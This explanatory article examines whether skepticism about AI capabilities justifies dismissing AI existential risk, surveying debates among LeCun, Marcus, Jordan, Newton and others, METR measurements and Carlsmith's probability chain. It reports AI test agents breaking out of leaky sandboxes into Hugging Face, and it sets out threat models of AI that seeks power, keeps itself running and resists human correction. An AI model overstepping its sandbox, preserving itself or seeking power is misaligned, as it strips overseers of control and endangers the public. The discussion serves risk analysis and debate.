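# Doubting AI's capabilities as a reason to dismiss AI risk

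## What does it mean to dismiss AI risk by doubting AI's capabilities?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "AI risk" usually means the chance that AI causes a civilization-scale disaster. The worst would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some prominent scientists think the chance is far from negligible. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found the modern field, puts the odds that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a November 2026 news report.

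Many people dismiss such warnings. Some think that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Others expect that people would notice a dangerous machine and stop it in time. Still others doubt that AI systems are, or will soon become, as capable as the warnings suppose. This last view is capability skepticism, and it concerns only what AI can do. Risk skepticism is the doubt, for whatever reason, that AI poses a serious chance of catastrophe. Capability skepticism doesn't by itself establish risk skepticism, so basing the second on the first requires a further argument.

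### The argument in steps

In its plainest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI catastrophe requires AI far more capable than today's.
2. AI will not become that capable, or not for a very long time.
3. So there is nothing to worry about now.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, came close to this form in Seoul on October 12, 2026. As 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news article, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He also argued that developers can tune a model to withhold dangerous answers, and that AI improves gradually, field by field, so no superhuman system could appear all at once.

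The first premise fits one kind of catastrophe much better than another. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) take "existential risk" to mean primarily the risk of human extinction, and they describe two routes to it. On the route that gets more attention in the literature, an AI system pursues goals that clash with human interests and escapes control. The argument is that people cannot state precisely what they want from a machine, and that a machine with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources. If it can also improve its own design, it may become far more capable than people in a short time and successfully resist their attempts to correct it. Those last stages require enormous ability, because people could switch off a less capable system. Swoboda and colleagues note that this route typically assumes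 artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks as humans do, or even superintelligence, which surpasses human thinking.

The other route to catastrophe is through accidents and deliberate misuse, which require much less capable AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Nobody would call that system generally intelligent. A skeptic who shows that AGI is far off would still have to argue that such tools could not lead to a catastrophe.

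The second premise, "not for a long time", also supports the conclusion, "nothing to worry about now", only if the delay outlasts the preparations and the forecaster is almost certain of it. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, is among the best-known critics of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He accepts something like this premise but rejects the conclusion. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from language models but would not bet the species on it, and that even a 5% chance that he is wrong would be reason to prepare immediately. He added that a global treaty tends to take a decade.

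Many warnings are also conditional. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that if humanity builds superintelligent AI with current methods, "it would go catastrophically wrong". A capability skeptic can agree and still expect no catastrophe, because he expects nobody to build it. His doubt lowers the probability that powerful AI is built, but not the conditional risk (the probability of catastrophe given that it is built). The rules of probability determine how much this reduces the total risk.

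### Three different doubts

People who accept the second premise may mean different things by it. The most modest claim is that present systems cannot do what their makers or admirers say they can. Naam's November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares popular charts of AI progress with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that real work inside the companies is messier than the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), that the tasks AI completes there are far shorter, and that the gap widened between June and October. Part of his explanation is that benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, which excludes messier ones. He makes little use of data from Anthropic because it has not published figures of the same quality. Naam still calls present capabilities impressive, and someone who shares his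 doubt can expect fast growth from a lower starting point.

A skeptic can separately doubt the trend and expect a plateau, meaning a lasting halt or sharp slowing in the growth of AI capabilities. Marcus has often speculated that progress might slow for five years, though he adds that it will not slow forever. LeCun doubts language models in particular. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026 he called them very limited and no viable path to humanlike intelligence. His company, AMI Labs, is building an alternative, "world models" that learn from reality and predict the consequences of actions. In Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he hopes that these will bring systems that plan and reason, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". If LeCun is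 right, language models could stall while AI as a whole keeps improving.

The broadest doubt is whether AI far beyond human ability is possible this century. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, comes nearest to this view. When an interviewer suggested that he found the concept of superintelligence absurd, he answered, in Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, "Not absurd, but let's say it's a science-fiction term." Hinton's case for superintelligence, as Jordan understands it, is that we know how the brain works, that we can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and that the copies can pool what they learn and so improve exponentially. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. Even if he is right about all of them, he has ruled out only one path to superintelligence.

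Evidence for one of these doubts does little to support the others. A chatbot's blunder in 2026 is evidence about what chatbots can do in 2026, but it is weak evidence about 2036 and almost none about what is possible by 2100. Only a sound case against superhuman AI this century would rule out the route by which a machine escapes control. A plateau would delay that outcome, and if present systems are weaker than believed, progress has farther to go. In Seoul, LeCun went from pointing out the weakness of present AI to dismissing AI takeover in general. He relied on the claim that progress is always gradual, and that claim needs its own defense.

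### Capabilities and forecasts in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months. On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Two weeks before the update, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast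 as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that its index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real gain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could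 shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Forecasters draw very different conclusions from all this. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, is likely to come in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and others with similar views, but adds that most people in this circle still expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he worries that some of his peers are overreacting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked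 and revised, reports central estimates for AGI in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models of computing power. The latest large survey of AI researchers it cites, from 2023, gives later dates, with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the one in a survey the year before, and the wording of a question can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. Different definitions explain some of the spread, but the review also finds that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often disagree widely about timelines. On this evidence, it is reasonable to doubt that superhuman AI will arrive in 2027, but much harder to defend being sure that it is many decades away.

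### Four combinations of views

Views on capability and views on risk can vary independently, and each of the four combinations has a prominent holder.

| | Sees grave danger | Sees little danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects very capable AI** | Daniel Kokotajlo | Yann LeCun (eventually, and not from language models) |
| **Doubts AI's capabilities** | Gary Marcus (of language models) | Michael I. Jordan |

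Kokotajlo holds the familiar position. He expects the explosion soon and is "scared, sad, and angry" about it. The other three are easiest to compare by their views on one event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Jordan blames bad engineering above all. He says chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. He accepts that AI can do damage but denies that such damage is a sign of machines that threaten the species.

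LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about the incident and is not worried "at all" about extinction. He said the agents did as they were asked, but the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them, "were leaky and horribly designed". He thinks better design would have prevented the incident. This resembles Jordan's view, but LeCun does expect machines that match people, and he has considered ones that are smarter. In tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*, a Croatian report that draws on the BBC, he compares our dealings with such machines to a political leader's dealings with staff who are often cleverer than the leader. He does worry that a few companies will come to control the AI through which people get their information. His calm about the distant future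 therefore rests on a belief that people can control capable machines, rather than on doubts that such machines will exist.

Marcus sees incidents of this kind as a reason to stop, and in Marcus (2026), *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, he calls for a public boycott and a pause. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," he writes, where p(doom) is the probability that AI destroys humanity. He thinks these machines are too unreliable to trust, not "too smart", and that people are giving them ever more power to act. He fears pathogens made with AI, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. In October 2026 he warned that AI will cost lives and that self-regulation is not enough, as Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Like LeCun, he doubts that AI will cause human extinction,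 but for a different reason. He accepts that superintelligence will presumably come eventually, but argues in Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, that its arrival would not explain how every human dies. He thinks people are too widely scattered and too resilient, and that they would fight back.

The table puts Marcus and LeCun in opposite corners, though their forecasts are similar. Both think that language models fall well short of human intelligence, both expect machines to reach it some day, and neither fears extinction. They disagree about whether unreliable systems with internet access are a grave danger now or an engineering fault that competent people can fix. A table like this one is of little use unless someone specifies the capability, the date and the harm in question.

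### Why the motive does not settle the matter

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. People on every side of this dispute see it in their opponents. The journalist Casey Newton has called AI skepticism a phony comfort, which Marcus rejects. Jordan suspects that young researchers who resign in protest enjoy feeling virtuous, and LeCun says that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". LeCun has a stake too, since his company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion on the premise that its rivals are starting with the wrong approach.

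Whether language models will stall depends on data, computing power and algorithms, not on anyone's motives for predicting it. A person who hopes for a stall may still be right to predict one, just as a patient who dreads surgery may be right that a lump is harmless. Rejecting the prediction because of the wish behind it is an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by its origin instead of by the evidence for it.

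Motives matter when readers have to take somebody's word. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic gave a commercial reason, that the material could speed up other developers. Some critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anyone who relies on the report therefore has to judge the people behind it as well as the findings. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis requires much less trust, because the code is public and anyone can rerun it.

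## Who says that doubting AI is a comfort, and how do the doubters reply?

An early round of this dispute took place in 2016. Two years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine far smarter than people might be disastrous, and that work on the problem should begin well in advance.

### Etzioni's survey and the 25-year horizon

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought the press was making too much of fears about AI. In March 2016 AAAI, a scholarly society for AI research, asked 193 of its fellows on his behalf when "we" would achieve superintelligence. The question used Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records 80 replies (41%). Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and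 25% chose never. Etzioni published the figures that September as evidence that experts see little threat.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Etzioni within weeks in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that he had asked respondents for a date, not about danger. He had declared anything past 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that people who gave late dates saw no threat. Russell was one of the 67.5% who gave a date that late, and he was worried. Bostrom thought that expert surveys put too little probability on late arrival, and he had written that his argument did not need a breakthrough to be near. He had also asked experts about harm, and more than half of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance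 that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's logic people should ignore climate change too. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The anecdote shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong, but not how often experts are. Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, insisted that claims about risk need data, and wrote that time would tell. The fellows have been right so far, since none of them expected superintelligence within ten years and that period ended in March 2026 without it. The 25-year mark falls in 2041, which no longer seems so far away.

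Dafoe and Russell accused Etzioni of a bad inference, not of wanting reassurance. Russell came closer to accusing doubters of wanting reassurance in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where he compared their attitude to that of a bus driver who heads for a cliff and trusts that the fuel will run out first. The comparison fits a researcher who works to make AI more capable and answers every worry by predicting that the work will fail, but not Marcus, who thinks AI progress will probably stall soon and still wants development to slow down.

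### Newton's two camps

In December 2024, Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, explicitly accused skeptics of finding comfort in doubting AI. His article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* described a divide he had noticed at a Berkeley conference. Critics who build or study AI systems thought that "AI is real and dangerous", while outside critics, who wrote newsletters and posted on social networks, thought that "AI is fake and sucks".

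In Newton's summary, the outsiders argue that language models only predict words and so cannot become superintelligent, that making them bigger brings shrinking gains, that these limits are permanent, and that investors will never get their money back. They conclude that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever. Newton replied that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, that technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the next year, and that GPT-4 correctly answered prompts with which Marcus had embarrassed its predecessors. He wrote that the skeptics were "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while developers raised the ceiling, and he feared that they would go on taking "a kind of phony comfort" in the idea that AI would soon disappear. He saw nothing wrong with hoping that progress would slow, as long as people also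 planned for the possibility that it wouldn't. His figures on users and spending are good evidence that AI is no fad, but they do little to show whether it is on the way to superintelligence.

Marcus saw two possible meanings in "phony comforts". If Newton meant that skeptics were insincere, Marcus could point out that he had made his case about neural networks in public since 1992, and that it had brought him ridicule from Sam Altman and Elon Musk and hate mail from their followers. If Newton meant that unnamed readers used such criticism to dismiss AI risk, Marcus found that silly too, because skeptics tend to document risks and few people find them comforting. He also rejected the choice between "fake" and "dangerous" because he thought an unreliable system could be dangerous. As for the prompts, he said that developers train new models on the examples he publishes, but the models still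 fail on slight variations.

Newton's text favors the second meaning. He conceded that Marcus doesn't quite call AI fake, but complained that Marcus's arguments are useful to people who do. The accusation is then about those people, and Newton identified few of them. When Benjamin Riley, a self-described AI skeptic who writes about education, asked him for names other than Marcus, Newton gave only the journalist Ed Zitron and the website Pivot to AI.

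Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* sorts the skeptics into nine kinds: cognitive scientists; linguists and neuroscientists; critics of AI art; critics of AI in schools; scholars of social harm; "neo-Luddite" commentators; a "Princeton school"; explainers of technical flaws; and Marcus, who fits several of the others. For each of the first eight, Riley asks whether the group thinks AI is fake or sucks. He answers "no" for seven and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites, the group in which he puts both of Newton's examples. As he describes them, only the Princeton school infers a low risk of extinction from a limit on AI's power, and its members still want regulation. Riley is a skeptic himself, and his list is a sketch, not a survey. The Last Invention's podcast episode *The AI Skeptics* (2026) sorts them into three camps: people who think AI is a grift, people who think language models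 are the wrong path, and people who expect a powerful technology to spread slowly.

In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Dave Karpf, an academic critic of the technology industry, says that the journalist Edward Ongweso Jr. also found Newton's framing glib. Karpf distinguishes two ways a technology can go wrong. It can work as intended but on a scale nobody planned for, which is Newton's worry, or institutions can come to depend on it while it still doesn't work. His example of the second is ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector that police departments spent millions on even though its error rate never fell far enough. He grants that skeptics have been slow to admit progress, but notes that enthusiasts have also made bad forecasts, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would replace radiologists within five years. Karpf is less forgiving of wrong predictions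 when more powerful people back them, which is a sensible rule for deciding whom to scrutinize.

Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, returned the accusation. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, Marx called belief in AGI wishful thinking and described AGI as a science-fiction dream of executives who "desperately want" their childhood stories to come true.

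Models have kept improving in the two years since, as Newton expected. But much of the gain came from training them to reason step by step, which gives Marcus some support too. He had told Newton that if generative AI improved, the cause would probably be something "beyond more data and compute".

### "Capability denial" on LessWrong

Newton's comforted readers may still exist, and people worried about AI have tried to describe them. *Capabilities Denial*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many such people gather, gave a name to claims that AI is much weaker than it really is. GPT-4 wrote most of the post from a user's prompt. Two years later, another contributor extended the idea, forecasting that the public and policymakers might come to deny abilities that nobody familiar with the technology disputes.

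The contributor thought dislike was the main reason people deny AI's abilities. Many people believe that whatever they dislike is bad in every way, so someone who hates AI will tend to think it incompetent too. Believing a conspiracy theory also lets people feel they have hidden knowledge. Other causes have nothing to do with what people want to believe: companies exaggerate, most people meet AI through the cheapest customer-service bots, and it takes training to appreciate an achievement like predicting how proteins fold. Denial would then weaken the warning about extinction, because people don't fear a machine they think is stupid.

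The contributor admitted that the evidence was weak. It consisted mainly of Reddit users dismissing real footage of Chinese humanoid robots as AI-generated, which denies one AI capability by assuming another. The contributor had found no polls and conceded that threads about job losses or extinction would have been just as easy to find.

Several commenters had simpler explanations. One thought that today's AI still seems dumb and that almost everyone will change their mind eventually. Another suggested that people who never learned how little computers understand see ChatGPT as a slightly better Google, so they notice no leap. A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, said the objection he hears most is that AI won't be very powerful, but he attributed most of the more cynical objections to ignorance of the facts. Another commenter reversed the comparison, saying that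 to outsiders, the people who expect AI to end the world are the fringe group busy generating evidence for its own belief.

### The charge against the left

In 2026 the accusers turned to the political left. In *The left is missing out on AI* (February 2026), Kagan-Kans quoted four left-leaning magazines that say chatbots merely predict or rearrange text. He traced the idea to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models. Bender holds that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot, in principle, learn meaning. No gain in ability could refute that claim. Kagan-Kans thinks many people who repeat it mistake a philosophical thesis for a measurement. He argues that if AI is fake, the only thing left to do is dispel the myth. In fall 2025 the magazine *N+1* predicted that the bubble would burst and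 progress would stall, a few weeks before three much stronger models came out.

He explains the doubt more by researchers' careers than by wishful thinking. Researchers who expect fast progress leave universities for companies, which have the computing power, so people who listen only to academics hear mostly doubters. He also admits that the doubters have reasons. The industry had just spent a decade promoting cryptocurrency, and its executives keep building a product that they say might destroy the world.

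In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the left-wing Dutch historian Rutger Bregman makes the same charge more forcefully. He compares his own side to climate deniers and lists its successive retreats: AI only mimics, then it passes tests but no serious business uses it, then businesses use it but the economics don't add up. The list combines claims by different people, so it doesn't show that any one of them retreated.

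The journalist Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* that unions, artists and environmental groups had led much of the opposition to AI, often successfully. He wondered whether the accusers' real aim was to change the terms of the debate. Catherine Bracy, whose group TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organizations in California, mostly sided with the accusers. She wrote in *The Critics are Right* that dismissing AI was widespread among her colleagues. But she thought it mattered little politically whether AGI was near, because AI was already reshaping society. Some politicians on the left do take the warnings seriously. In November 2026 Common Dreams reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

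Many doubters are busy organizing, which they probably wouldn't be if doubting AI's power mainly soothed them. But their campaigns mostly concern jobs, art and energy, so Kagan-Kans may still be right that few on the left are working on, say, a treaty to slow a race to superintelligence. The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* reports another answer, from the essayist Freddie deBoer, that a real upheaval won't need anyone to shout "pay attention!" The columnist replied that it might come as a flood, so it is wise to think beforehand.

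### Who changed their mind in 2026?

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that his former employers were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, as Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* recounts.

Some of the best-known doubters did not change their minds. Marcus defended Coxon against smears and valued his account of what people inside the companies believe, but argued that the constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, again attributed the warnings to the industry's interests, though that is a less plausible motive for Coxon, who had just quit. In Prospect, Bender objected to the news media's choice of experts. None of these replies depends on a new forecast that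 AI will stall.

The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the idea of superintelligence. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals through people to machines, and that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026) that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that some successor will surpass people. He also charged that Pinker had found further gains implausible at each stage since GPT-2, in 2019. Readers can check this charge against Pinker's dated remarks. If it holds, it is a reason to discount his next forecast, but it doesn't show whether wishful thinking caused his errors, since someone who sincerely expected little progress would have made the same forecasts. Pinker wrote about the dispute again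 in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, whose subtitle separates AI safety from "AI doom".

The philosopher Dan Williams writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that it "would be nice to dismiss" the prospect of imminent superintelligence as the ramblings of charlatans, but that this would be wrong. He separates the direction in which AI is heading from its speed and scale, so a skeptic can concede the direction and still dispute the speed and scale.

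### Motives and moods

The claim that people doubt AI because doubt is comforting can be tested only if it specifies who those people are and what they would gain from doubting, and implies that they judge evidence differently from others who know as much. Louis Rosenberg's essay *The rise of AI denialism* meets none of these conditions. Rosenberg thinks society is entering denial, the first stage of grief, because people may soon lose their "cognitive supremacy". Mind Matters (2026) objected that he doesn't name a single denialist. His diagnosis also can't be disproved, because he treats disagreement as a symptom of denial. Marx's remark about executives and their childhood stories has much the same problem. Newton's charge of "phony comfort" is only a little better, since Newton could name two examples but not what either gained.

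Other charges are specific enough to check. May, in *Why smart people make weak arguments*, suggests that intellectuals and artists accept poor arguments against AI because it threatens their livelihoods. Researchers could show the same poor argument to people in more and less threatened occupations and compare how they judge it. One LessWrong commenter had seen people argue that others should doubt AI's abilities because doubt would pop the financial bubble sooner. Those people state their motive openly. The doubters' suspicion of companies can also be checked. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends reading announcements of new models as advertising to customers and investors, and outsiders can compare the announcements with independent tests.

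May's suggestion has some support from within a threatened profession. In a comment on Kagan-Kans's essay, a historian wrote that colleagues in the humanities often say ChatGPT gets everything wrong, and called this "just cope" in the face of students who no longer write their own essays. This is one person's impression, and the colleagues may also doubt ChatGPT because they have seen many bad AI essays.

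## When is it reasonable for doubts about capability to lower an estimate of risk?

How far a doubt about AI's capabilities should lower an estimate of risk is a matter of arithmetic, whatever the motive behind the doubt.

Let A be the statement that someone builds powerful AI by 2100, and C the statement that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. "Powerful" here means able to outdo the best people at work that brings power, such as research, strategy, hacking and persuasion. Then

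P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A) + P(not A) × P(C|not A)

P(A) is the probability that someone builds powerful AI in time, which capability skeptics argue should be lower. P(C|A), the probability of C given A, is the conditional risk. P(not A) is 1 minus P(A), so if P(A) is 90%, P(not A) is 10%. P(C|not A) is the probability of catastrophe without powerful AI, for instance if a terrorist uses a weaker system to design a pathogen. The formula adds the probabilities of the two ways a catastrophe could happen, with powerful AI and without it, and it holds whatever the four numbers are.

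Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if powerful AI is built and zero if it isn't. Someone who thinks powerful AI is 90% likely should then put the overall risk at 9%, and someone who thinks it is 9% likely should put it at 0.9%. The second person's estimate is ten times lower because they doubt AI's capabilities, and that reasoning is sound. But 0.9% is about 1 in 111, and few people would accept that chance of a new dam drowning a city.

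The example holds the conditional risk at 10%, but a change of mind about capability may change that number too. Someone who comes to expect powerful AI in 2090 instead of 2035 may also expect researchers to have learned how to control it by then, so both factors fall. But someone who doubts AI because it is unreliable may think an unreliable system would be especially dangerous if it became powerful, so the higher conditional risk partly offsets the lower probability of powerful AI.

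### Carlsmith's chain of six probabilities

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the problem more finely. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered the possibility that AI systems with badly chosen goals would seek power over people, because power helps with almost any goal. He broke the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same steps to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith compared their answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

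| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outdoes the best people at powerful kinds of work, makes plans, and understands what power over people would bring | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
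| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

The last step depends on Carlsmith's definition of an existential catastrophe as any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilization. He therefore has to ask whether a permanent loss of human power would do that.

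Only the first row is about what AI will be able to do. Carlsmith's other five figures multiply to 7.9%, so if they stay the same, the total is 7.9% times the figure in the first row. At 80%, the superforecasters' figure, the total is 6.3%, and at 30% it is 2.4%. At 10% it is 0.8%, which is six or seven times lower than Carlsmith's 5% but still almost 1 in 100. Carlsmith wrote that going below about 10% on this step seemed to him "weirdly confident".

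The superforecasters were less worried than Carlsmith even though they thought powerful AI was more likely. Their first three figures combined make the risk twice as high as his, but their last three make it about 50 times lower. They doubted that AI systems seeking power would do so much damage, that the damage would grow into a loss of human control, and that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this last question as largely one of ethics, where a forecaster's record counts for less.

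He soon concluded that his own 5% was too low, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. His 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* explains why. An overall estimate of 5%, with a 65% chance that such systems become feasible, implied that he would be about 92% confident of avoiding this kind of catastrophe if they arrived. When he imagined facing machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. If he kept the 65%, a total above 10% means that he had raised the risk if such systems are feasible from about 8% to more than 15%. In late 2025 he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. He gave no end date, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

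Anyone whose low estimate of risk rests on doubts about capability can use Carlsmith's check, which is to ask how high they would put the risk if powerful AI arrived. He illustrates it with a boat on a river, an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. A passenger who passes that point without seeing a sign should raise her estimate to 10%, but no higher. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of powerful AI at 9% and the total risk at 0.9% implies a 10% risk if powerful AI arrives. If she suspects she would then put the risk at 50%, her estimate today should be 4.5%.

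### Can anyone trust numbers like these?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, uses an example from Sherlock Holmes. Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them, and that his behavior is otherwise predictable. Nobody has a comparable model of AI and its makers. Carlsmith largely concedes this, calling his own estimates unstable and subjective. He reports that optimistic and pessimistic choices for the six steps give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and notes that the people he discusses the subject with are heavily selected for worrying about it.

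This objection applies equally to a skeptic who calls the risk negligible, since that is also a claim about probability. The formula is useful even without numbers, because it separates disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive from disagreement about what would happen if it did.

Other critics think long chains push estimates down. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so each added step tends to shrink the total. When judging a later step, they may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier ones have already happened. The superforecasters' answers are consistent with this worry, since their six figures multiply to 0.2%, but they said 1% when Good Judgment asked for the overall probability. Some of that gap may arise because the product of the median answers need not equal the median of each person's product. Carlsmith's total is also a lower bound, because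 an AI catastrophe could happen without all six steps. He thought power-seeking AI that doesn't fit the steps might add a percentage point or two.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, rather than what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If six things had to go right, each with a 90% chance, the chance that all six would go right is only 53%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of Carlsmith's draft, similarly noted that estimating the risk at 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen before 2070, which the commenter called "an awful lot of confidence". The choice of framing affects how much slow progress should reassure a skeptic. A world without powerful AI by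 2070 counts as safe in Carlsmith's argument, but on the reviewer's framing it may just not have faced the problem yet.

### From "no catastrophe" back to "no powerful AI"

A lower estimate of risk can also be a reason to doubt that powerful AI will be developed. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that powerful AI will be developed, and no risk of an AI catastrophe without it. If she then becomes certain that AI will cause no catastrophe by 2100, she should think powerful AI less likely, because she has ruled out some futures with powerful AI and none without it.

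The size of the change depends on the conditional risk. Picture 100 equally likely futures, 50 with powerful AI and 50 without. If the conditional risk is 20%, 10 of the first 50 end in catastrophe. She crosses them out, which leaves 40 futures with powerful AI among the remaining 90, so P(A) falls only from 50% to 44%. If the conditional risk is 90%, she crosses out 45, which leaves 5 among 55, and P(A) falls to 9%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the general formula. With r for the conditional risk,

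new P(A) = P(A) × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − P(A) × r)

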